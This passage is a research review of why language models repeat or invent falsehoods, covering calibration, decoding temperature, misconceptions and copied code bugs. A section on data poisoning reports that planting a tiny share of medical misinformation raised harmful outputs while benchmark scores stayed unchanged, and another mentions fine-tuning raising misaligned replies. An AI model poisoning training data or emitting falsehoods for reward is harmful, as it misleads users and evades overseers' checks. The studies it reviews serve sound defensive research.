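A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts has their average accuracy, so it can't be more accurate than the best of them. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time.

The assumption that every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example is essential. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each always right about their own field and always wrong about the other's, and each writes only about their own. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each would score 50%, while a model that imitated their writing would score 100%, even at temperature 1.

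Lowering the temperature lets a model outperform the best expert in its training data whenever the most probable answer is right more often than that expert. Zhang and colleagues prove this for one expert who makes random mistakes, and for several experts who are each reliable in one area and guess elsewhere. Suppose ten specialists each know a different field and guess among 20 possible answers on questions outside it. On any question, one specialist knows the right answer and the other nine each pick it 5% of the time, so a model trained equally on all ten gives it a probability of 14.5% and each wrong answer 4.5%. Sampling from these probabilities would be right 14.5% of the time, as would each specialist on a test that covers all ten fields equally. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable answer, would always be right.

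### Chess players who make different mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the text of each game's moves and result, not the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

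At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. In the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning from a position rose by only about 2 percentage points, but the gains were concentrated in a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

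The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were too similar. A player rated 1000 may be like a 1500 player who makes extra mistakes at random, which a vote among many such players would cancel, but a player rated 1500 also lacks skill that a 2000 player has, and a vote can't supply it. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves did vary less in the stronger groups' games. But the researchers didn't change the variety of moves while keeping skill constant, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

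### A hundred experts who are mostly wrong

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work to factual statements. They built a network of facts about fictional people, countries and other things, and created simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts. For each fact an expert didn't know, the expert believed a falsehood that swapped the right person, country or occupation for another of the same type. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the experts' statements.

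With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, greedy decoding answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The model therefore sampled errors at about their base rate of 80%, while giving the correct answer the highest probability on most questions.

The right answer was usually the most common one because the experts made their mistakes independently. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer. If the other 80 are spread evenly over 50 wrong answers, fewer than two experts give each one. With only a few experts, a wrong answer can easily be as common as the right one or more common, and Abreu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on having enough experts.

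Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, and that a vote then fails. They propose that a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. In a second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular topics, and was more likely to write about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, and it improved as experts kept more strictly to their own topics. This works by changing the data, since a misconception makes up a small share of the training statements if the people who hold it seldom write about it.

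### Small doses of misinformation

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled the share of errors on each question. Studies of *data poisoning*, in which someone plants false text in a training set, usually report the share of the whole training set instead. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in a popular training set. When the misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, harmful completions increased by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

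The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the error rate is thousands of times higher than the base rate. Suppose a training set has 100 million documents and 0.001% of them, or 1,000, make the same false claim about a drug. If only 500 other documents discuss the drug, the base rate of error on that question is 67%. Alber and colleagues found that names of specific medications were among the rarest medical terms in their training set, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common. The same number of false documents would therefore affect answers about a rarely mentioned drug much more than answers about blood pressure.

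The unchanged benchmark scores also make sense, since errors about a few topics have little effect on a test of other things. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o similarly kept about the same scores on general medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

Studies that fine-tune models on varying mixtures of right and wrong answers differ on how much error it takes to harm performance. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a dramatic drop in GPT-4o's performance when only 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, and describes the models as catastrophically unreliable once less than half was correct. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), the small model Gemma-2B learned about as much from worked solutions of which 25% were flawed as from correct solutions written by people, but its accuracy fell steadily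 as the flawed share rose from there to 100%.

GPT-4o was already nearly perfect on the tasks, so any error it learned made it worse. If it had started with a 1% error rate and then matched a 10% base rate, its error rate would have increased tenfold. Gemma-2B, by contrast, still had much to learn, and a flawed solution can contain useful steps. *Shape of Thought* found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers could improve reasoning more than correct human-written ones. The share of wrong final answers is therefore a poor measure of how much of the data is false.

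Fine-tuning on errors can also have effects that a base rate doesn't explain. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* found that dangerous and misaligned replies increased along with the wrong answers, especially when the errors were subtle. Matching the share of errors on each question wouldn't by itself produce dangerous replies, which are easier to explain if the examples also change what kind of speaker the model imitates.

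When the text before an answer reveals the answer's quality, a model can learn to predict differently after corrupted text than after clean text. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes training GPT-2 models on web text with increasing amounts of incorrect data. Log loss rose only slightly on clean test text but substantially on the noisy training text. One possible reason is that the models learned to recognise corrupted text, so the errors had little effect on their predictions after clean text. Low loss on clean text doesn't guarantee true answers, though, since a fluent falsehood can look exactly like clean text.

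### Which errors survive

For a maximiser, true statements don't have to be in the majority. They only have to outnumber each separate falsehood. Suppose that a share e of the statements on a question is false and that these are spread evenly over n different wrong answers. The truth is the mode when 1 − e > e/n, which means that

e < n/(n + 1).

| Different wrong answers | Base rate of error below which the truth is the mode |
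| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 50 | 98.0% |

Scattered errors are therefore easy to filter out, but mostly through decoding rather than training. Training alone raised the share of correct solutions in Krestnikov's models only from 50% to 59%, whereas greedy decoding in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues raised accuracy from about 20% to more than 80%. A model that samples at temperature 1 gets little of this benefit, so it repeats scattered errors at close to their base rate.

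Models learn most of the coherent errors in their training data, and greedy decoding then removes only those that are less common than the truth. Changing the temperature does not remove errors that a model memorises from a single document, because the model has no competing answer.

Most real questions have both a common myth and scattered mistakes among their wrong answers. If 40% of statements are true, 35% repeat the myth and 25% are scattered mistakes, greedy decoding gives the true answer even though the base rate of error is 60%. If the myth grows to 45% and the scattered mistakes shrink to 15%, the base rate is still 60%, but greedy decoding gives the myth.

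## Whether sampled answers track accuracy in language models

Researchers seldom know the base rate of errors about a given question in a large language model's training data, because nobody has counted the true and false statements. But they can ask the model the same question many times and check whether its most frequent answers are the most likely to be right. If the model is well calibrated, answers that make up 70% of its replies to a question should be right about 70% of the time.

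### Fifty replies to each question

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 tests of this kind on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tests used four sets of open-ended questions: school word problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and hard factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt began with five example questions and their answers, and the researchers drew 50 replies at temperature 1.

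To count different wordings of the same answer together, the researchers used a program or a second language model, Qwen3-14B, to reduce each reply to its core answer. On the factual questions, Qwen3-14B also judged which answers meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 replies name Canberra and 15 name Sydney, the tested model's confidence is 70%, and its most common answer counts as right. Over up to 10,000 questions per set, the researchers compared this confidence with the share of most common answers that were right. The *calibration error* is roughly the average gap between the two.

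Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a full sentence. Neither size nor accuracy made a noticeable difference. A small model that gets few answers right can still be calibrated, provided its answers vary from sample to sample on the questions it can't answer.

The calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on the competition mathematics show how much the result depends on post-training and on the style of reply:

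| Version and style of reply | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, one sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning first | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, one sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, reasoning first | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

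An error of 0.95 is close to the maximum. The post-trained models gave almost the same short answer in every sample, and it was almost always wrong. Some models, especially the Qwen ones, reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers discarded those replies, so the ones behind this result may not be typical.

### Easy gains in log loss

Log loss scores one token at a time, so it isn't obvious why an imperfect model would be calibrated about the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that pretraining removes any error that a simple correction could fix.

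Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of c, and let a be the share of them on which the favourite is the reference answer. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite by e^s, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. The favourite's new probability is

q = c·e^s / (c·e^s + 1 − c)

and the slope of the expected log loss with respect to s works out as q − a. With no correction, s is zero and the slope is c − a. Unless c equals a, a small step in one direction lowers the loss.

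For example, if a model gives its favourite answer 70% probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability to 60% lowers its expected log loss by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023, per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction that depends only on its confidence would lower its expected loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds such corrections, and have partial proofs.

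The model also has to be able to apply the correction. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer in any wording, it has to shift probabilities from the first token onwards. To do that, it must estimate how likely its reply is to give Paris as the answer before it starts writing. The researchers tested this on five Qwen2.5 base models in three styles of reply. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict the distribution of its final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where this was easy to learn. The add-ons predicted badly and calibration was poor when the models reasoned first and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

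The mechanism also depends on when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which may be why some classifiers are severely overconfident.

### Correct answers and common answers

All these tests use an answer key as the standard of comparison, so good calibration on them doesn't reveal what share of documents get a fact wrong.

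A model that perfectly imitates its training text is calibrated only if answers backed by 70% of the documents are right 70% of the time. It would be underconfident if such answers were always right, as they might be for capital cities, and very overconfident on popular myths. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it isn't representative of the training text.

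A model trained only on true documents could produce the same calibration curve. It would learn many facts only partly and divide its probability among a few plausible answers, in proportion to how often guesses of that kind are right. Much of a model's uncertainty on trivia probably comes from this partial learning, though the experiment can't distinguish it from uncertainty caused by disagreement among documents. The five examples at the start of each prompt may also have led the models to imitate a careful quiz writer.

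The results show that a base model sampled at temperature 1 gives its most probable answer about as often as that answer is right. This is probability matching, which typically lowers accuracy. On questions where the model has 70% confidence in its most probable answer, a single sampled answer is right between 49% and 58% of the time, depending on how often the less common answers are right. The most common answer across many samples is right 70% of the time.

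### After post-training

The calibration argument applies only to a model trained with a proper scoring rule, and a reward for right answers is not one. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a Mistral base model with two versions derived from it. One was trained on example replies with log loss, and the other was trained further by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to favour the better one. The preference-trained version was badly calibrated, while the other two models were better. More broadly, most of the miscalibrated post-trained models were overconfident.

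Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change on six pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The reply is a single letter, so they could read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly instead of sampling. They also tested the tuned models with and without the *chat template*, the markers that divide a conversation into turns by the user and the assistant. Averaged over the six pairs, the results were:

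| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2% |
| Instruction-tuned, without chat template | 71.8% | 19.3% |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 22.0% |

The paper reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by an average of 13.1 points. In relative terms, accuracy rose by about 5%, while calibration error roughly tripled. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 2.7 points. The combined effect of tuning and the template varied widely across models. Calibration error rose from 5.7% to 10.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2% to 42.1% for Gemma 3 4B.

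Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the tuned models to rate their confidence in a given answer. The ratings were higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving an answer into the user's turn before asking for a rating therefore improves calibration without retraining.

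Instruction tuning makes language models more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning on three multiple-choice tests. The calibration error of the answer probabilities was higher after tuning in all nine comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%, but its calibration error rose from 4.4% to 21.3%.

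The two studies differ on how tuning affects the calibration of confidence that a model states in words. Proskurina and colleagues found that calibration improved in six of nine comparisons, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally found that it worsened. One possible reason is that Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about the wrong options.

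It is also unclear which kind of post-training impairs calibration. Training on example replies uses log loss, so in theory it should preserve calibration, and the Mistral comparison is consistent with this. But *BaseCal* (2026), which measured confidence from token probabilities in open-ended answers, found that several post-training methods all impaired the calibration of Olmo2 models. Even with a proper scoring rule, a model becomes calibrated to its training examples, and the questions it later faces may be harder.

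### Errors that come back every time

An overconfident model repeats more of its errors across samples, so a second draw is less likely to remove them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 questions ten times. It was right every time on 963 questions (48.2%), wrong every time on 729 (36.5%), and sometimes right and sometimes wrong on only 308.

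These counts limit how much luck could have contributed. The model got 729 questions wrong in all ten tries, which accounts for 7,290 wrong replies. The 308 mixed questions had between one and nine wrong replies each, or 308 to 2,772 in total. So at least 72% of all wrong replies came from questions the model never got right. Always taking the most common answer would have helped on some of the mixed questions, but that answer was right on fewer than half of them. A model that is wrong all ten times isn't necessarily repeating the same answer, since it could invent a new birthday in each reply.

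After post-training, agreement among a model's samples can still help predict whether an answer is correct, even if the rate of agreement doesn't match the rate of accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that, for five Qwen3 models, agreement among 100 replies predicted correctness better than the probabilities that the matching base models gave to the same answers.

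Much less is public about the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included calibration results and showed how training on human feedback affected them.

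### Reasoning before the answer

In *chain-of-thought* prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This made base models underconfident, the opposite of the effect of post-training. On the school word problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most common final answer was almost always right but often had only a weak lead over the rest. For example, if 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in different places, the model's confidence is 60%, yet its most common answer is right nearly every time on questions like this one.

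The proposed mechanism explains the failure. A model that has to work through several steps can't predict its answer before it starts, so it can't adjust the first token to correct its final confidence. The post-trained models were also underconfident on the school problems when they reasoned first. On the competition problems they were overconfident, perhaps because many of their chains contained the same mistake.

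When the most common answer is almost always right, even though many samples differ from it, choosing that answer is more accurate than sampling once. In the example, a single sample is wrong 40% of the time, and taking the most common answer across many samples would correct nearly all of those errors. The 40% reflects how often a slip occurs somewhere in a long calculation, and needn't match any share of false statements in the training data.

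### Asking a model to predict

In other experiments, researchers give a model the odds and record its answers. These experiments resemble the guessing games that psychologists play with people, except that some ask the model to predict an outcome, for which maximising is best, and others ask it to *imitate* a random process, for which matching is correct.

In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian gave GPT-4o mini the results of 100 coin flips or 100 draws from a bag of black and white balls. In each case, 70 had one result and 30 had the other. Half of the prompts gave the totals and half listed every result. The model then predicted either the next outcome or the next ten. Zaroukian ran each version of the prompt 20 times, each time in a new conversation, for 320 responses.

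When asked for one outcome, the model overwhelmingly named the more common one. When asked for ten, it neither matched nor maximised, naming the more common outcome 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls. If the next flips also came up 70/30, its coin predictions would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 58% for matching and 70% for maximising. When the prompt listed the individual results, the model usually miscounted them, once reporting 62 black and 48 white out of 100, so it may have been working from the wrong odds. It may also have taken a request for ten outcomes as a request for a realistic-looking sequence.

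GPT-4o behaved more like a maximiser in the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which the player guesses which of two types of box hides a token and then bets on the guess. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that it consistently chose the more common type under most wordings of the prompt, but its bets hardly changed as the odds went from 6:4 to 9:1. Choosing this way requires knowing only which type is more common, whereas betting sensibly also requires taking into account how much more common it is.

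### Asking a model to randomise

If a prompt says that a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, a calibrated model would complete it with "red" 50.3% of the time. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. Whatever the numbers, GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour that came first in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B often favoured the one that came second.

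Direct requests to answer with a given probability fail in a similar way. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, in separate calls. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls. Its answers switched almost completely from "0" to "1" as the requested probability passed 50%, and seven other models did the same. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest setting allowed, had essentially no effect. In a genetics problem where the best policy was to choose gene A 40% of the time, all five models tested worked out the 40% but almost never chose A.

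Post-training seems to be part of the cause. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 and looked at the probabilities of the first token. The post-trained Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit and 31% on another, while its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that instruction-tuned models sampled worse than their base models in every family they could compare, and that the gap grew with each stage of post-training. The tuned models could still describe the distributions. Their error against real survey data fell by more than half when they were asked to describe how respondents would answer instead of simulating the respondents one at a time.

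In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) repeated the test in November 2026 with six newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In one task, the model had to choose between two letters, picking one of them with a stated probability from 1% to 99%. When the models reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, four of the six always chose the more probable letter. Luna chose the other letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

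The models missed the requested probabilities by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. A player who always chose the more likely letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would miss by 15.4 points. Qwen3.8 did worse when it reasoned first, with an average error of 18.4 points compared with 9.1 when it answered immediately.

Foster also had the models play a version of *matching pennies*, in which a predictable player loses out. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Their prizes, in multiples of a base amount, are:

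| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other gains nothing by favouring one option. If Row plays Top with probability r, Column is indifferent when r + 2(1 − r) = 2r + (1 − r), which gives r = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability l, Row is indifferent when kl + (1 − l) = l + 2(1 − l), which gives l = 1/k. A bigger prize for Row should therefore change Column's choices and leave Row's at 50/50.

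The models moved towards their own prize instead. With k at 8, all six played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when playing Row after reasoning. People played Top 96% of the time in an earlier laboratory study. With k at 2, the models' overall share of Top was close to the correct 50%, but only because Foster had varied the order of the options. Gemma 4 chose the first option in all 1,440 replies. In many replies, the models correctly calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single choice, in one case with the words "But since I have to pick one".

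Giving the models a random-number tool largely solved the simpler task. The average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points, about what chance would produce in samples of that size. The tool helped less in the game because some models stopped using it when their own prize was large. Gemma 4 drew a number in only 7% of its decisions when k was 4 or 8.

The models also failed to choose randomly when they could see their previous choices. When asked to choose a named letter with probability one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten. Independent draws would do so in about 12. The model seems to have matched the requested proportion within each sequence, like the students who put exactly seven rings on green cups.

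### Random errors without a request

These failures don't show that modern language models always choose the most probable answer, so the models could still be stating falsehoods by chance. The percentage in a prompt is separate from the probabilities the sampler uses. To follow a request for 49%, a model would have to give one token a probability of 49%, and rewards for single correct replies give it little practice at that.

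GPT-4o gives "red" a probability of 99.7% in the marble example, so sampling at temperature 1 yields about three blues in a thousand draws. At temperature 2, the share of blue rises only to about 5%, still far from the required 49.7%. When a model reasons first, its reasoning may fix the answer before it writes the final token.

A factual question gives no percentages for its possible answers, and a model may spread its probability across several of them simply because it is unsure. The same sampler then produces different answers in different conversations, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for one person's birthday. When Qwen3-8B was asked for a random digit, it put 97% of its probability on two of the ten digits. But after Puri and colleagues trained it further with a right-or-wrong reward, 59% of its answers to questions with missing information were still distinct.

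Post-training narrows a model's distributions over both random choices and factual answers, but unevenly. A model asked to choose a letter with 49% probability can put almost all its probability on one letter, yet still split its probability between two dates when asked a factual question. Coin-flip experiments therefore can't establish whether a released model samples its false statements by chance. Testing this requires asking the model factual questions repeatedly and recording whether its wrong answers change.

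## Falsehoods in released models: copied, preferred or drawn by chance

A falsehood stated by a released model may be copied from its training data, or it may be something that no training document contains. It may also be the answer that the model *prefers*, meaning only that it has a higher probability than the alternatives, or a less probable answer that the sampler happened to draw. A falsehood can be both copied and drawn by chance, as when a model gives Canberra a 70% probability as the capital of Australia but answers "Sydney", an error found in its training data.

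### Common misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, superstition or conspiracy theory. They tested several language models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues call this an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that has a high likelihood on the training distribution. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is really 152,643. That error came from not having learned multiplication well enough, so larger models should make fewer like it. But larger models should also get better at imitating people, and so repeat more of their misconceptions. Lin and colleagues found the pattern that this argument predicts, which they call *inverse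 scaling*:

| Version of GPT-3, by number of parameters | True answers | True and informative answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

A human participant gave 94% true answers, and 87% that were both true and informative.

The middle column overstates how truthful the small models are, because it counts "I have no comment" and uninformative replies as true. For example, the smallest version answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror." As the models grew, they gave fewer uninformative answers and more false ones, while the share of useful true answers hardly changed after the first increase in size. The small models' evasion can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version that compared the probabilities of true and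 false reference answers.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the questions were hard for some reason other than the misconceptions, such as odd phrasing, by changing one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. For example, GPT-3 falsely said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these control questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores, and GPT-3 said that goldfish have a three-second memory under both wordings tested.

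The low scores don't estimate a base rate of error, because Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke false answers. They arrived at 437 of the questions by also discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. On the other 380, which weren't filtered this way, the largest GPT-3 was still less truthful than the smallest.

These falsehoods were also not drawn by chance, because the main results used greedy decoding. Larger models again did worse when Lin and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.

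The share of true answers depended heavily on the supposed speaker. With example answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist, only 12.5% of the largest GPT-3's answers were true. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had been told to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 58.1% were true, the best result in the study. But only 21.4% were both true and informative, compared with 18.2% under the standard prompt, so nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer or other uninformative replies.

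Lin and colleagues concluded that training models for something other than imitating web text was a more promising way to make them truthful than making them larger. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GPT-3 in *Truthful AI* (2021). Prompting it to answer accurately helped considerably, but it still repeated misconceptions, and they proposed training models explicitly for truthfulness. They worried more about future systems rewarded for clicks or sales, which could learn to produce whichever falsehoods earn the most reward, possibly without their developers knowing.

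### Misconceptions in newer models

The decline in truthfulness with size later reversed in some models. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and Gopher, whose developers had filtered its data more heavily. Among the largest of these models, truthfulness rose with size. An early Anthropic model also became more truthful as it grew, but only after training that built in a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. Without that training, it still became less truthful with size. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning ability and truthfulness are negatively related in base models below a critical size and rise together above it, with all current frontier models above that size.

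Wizwand's leaderboard *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)* (2026) lists scores of about 82 for Qwen3-235B and 80 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These scores are hard to compare with the 58% from 2021 because researchers use the benchmark in several formats. The questions and answers have also been public for five years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

A test on a narrower subject was less favourable to the models. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared how often people and language models endorsed myths about autism. People did significantly better on 18 of 28 items, especially on myths about social and emotional capacities, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy. The models did better on widely debunked myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. Frequent debunking would explain this difference, because it adds corrections to the training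 data alongside the myths, but the study didn't trace any answer to its source. About a fifth of the human participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have helped them.

### Copied bugs

Programmers' mistakes allow a more exact test of copying, because public records often include both the faulty code and its correction. For *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan collected 153 cases in which a programmer had introduced a security vulnerability into a C or C++ project. They deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then asked Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, to continue the code.

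Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%) and wrote the programmer's later fix in 39 (25.5%). In the other 63, its code matched neither, and nobody checked whether that code was secure. Most matches were exact, but three graduate students classified 24 near matches by majority vote.

The study included only cases in which a human had erred, so its 33.3% is not a base rate of error. Suppose that programmers write a certain kind of code 1,000 times and introduce a vulnerability 100 times. A study of those 100 cases might find that Copilot repeats 33 of the vulnerabilities. If Copilot made no mistakes in the other 900, its overall error rate would be 3.3%, compared with the programmers' 10%. If it erred in 10% of the other 900, its rate would be 12.3%, higher than theirs.

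The same selection undermines the comparison with people. Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, since it avoided many vulnerabilities that the developers had introduced. But the developers' failure rate was 100% because only cases where they had failed were included, and other programmers would presumably have avoided some of the mistakes too.

Copilot wrote the fix more often for more recently published vulnerabilities, in 40.6% of cases from 2019 compared with 15.7% from 2017. The share of cases in which it repeated the vulnerability stayed close to a third. Asare and colleagues couldn't see Copilot's training data, so they couldn't tell whether it had memorised the fixes, the bugs or both.

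In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023), Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated a study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, who had found that about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable. The replication covered only Python, where the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3% in a newer version of Copilot. These percentages don't measure how often a user would get vulnerable code, because both studies removed duplicate suggestions before counting. If Copilot wrote the same secure program 20 times and five different vulnerable ones once each, the count would show five vulnerable suggestions out of six, rather than five out of 25.

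Copilot's first suggestion could also differ from most of its suggestions. In one scenario involving SQL injection, an attack that inserts malicious commands into a database query, 19 of 27 distinct suggestions were vulnerable, but the first was secure.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Java projects. Each model saw the code before the faulty line and had to write that line. On average, the models produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy completions, 44% were identical to the historical bug, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. These cases, too, were chosen because a programmer had made a mistake.

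An identical bug is good evidence of copying but doesn't prove it. In one example, the programmer needed the outlines of two shapes, p1 and p2, but wrote p1 both times, and GPT-3.5 did the same. The model could have memorised that file, or it could have produced the same error independently, since the code just above the gap it had to fill made p1 a likely continuation.

More recent studies measure how often generated code is insecure, without comparing it with a particular human mistake. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 380,800 programs, 100 from each of 32 models for each of 119 tasks. The tasks involved security-relevant operations, but their descriptions didn't mention security. In all seven model families, newer models wrote secure, working programs more often than older ones, but every family still produced working programs that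 failed the security tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) found a larger gap between working code and secure code in six frontier coding agents. Their code passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of tasks, but the best agent passed both functional and security tests on only 25%.

Imitation could explain part of this gap. Secure code often needs an extra check that the request doesn't mention, and a model that writes what programmers usually write will omit the check whenever they do. But the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a benchmark, SusVibes, in which most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. The base rates of error for these tasks are unknown, so none of these results shows whether models match them.

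### Errors that no document contains

A model can prefer a false answer that it hasn't copied. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks with one right answer, such as decoding a simple cipher. On the cipher, it got 51% right when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an improbable string of words. When asked to count the letters in two lists, one of 30 and one of 29, it answered 30 both times. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, which was enough to favour the wrong answer even if GPT-4 had never seen anyone miscount that list.

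Models also invent software package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named by five recent models didn't exist, depending on the model. The best of the five did about as well as the best model from 2024. A few of these names may come from mistakes in the training data, but a model can also assemble a plausible name from familiar parts, much as it supplies a date for a birthday that wasn't in its training data.

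### False answers that the model rated lower

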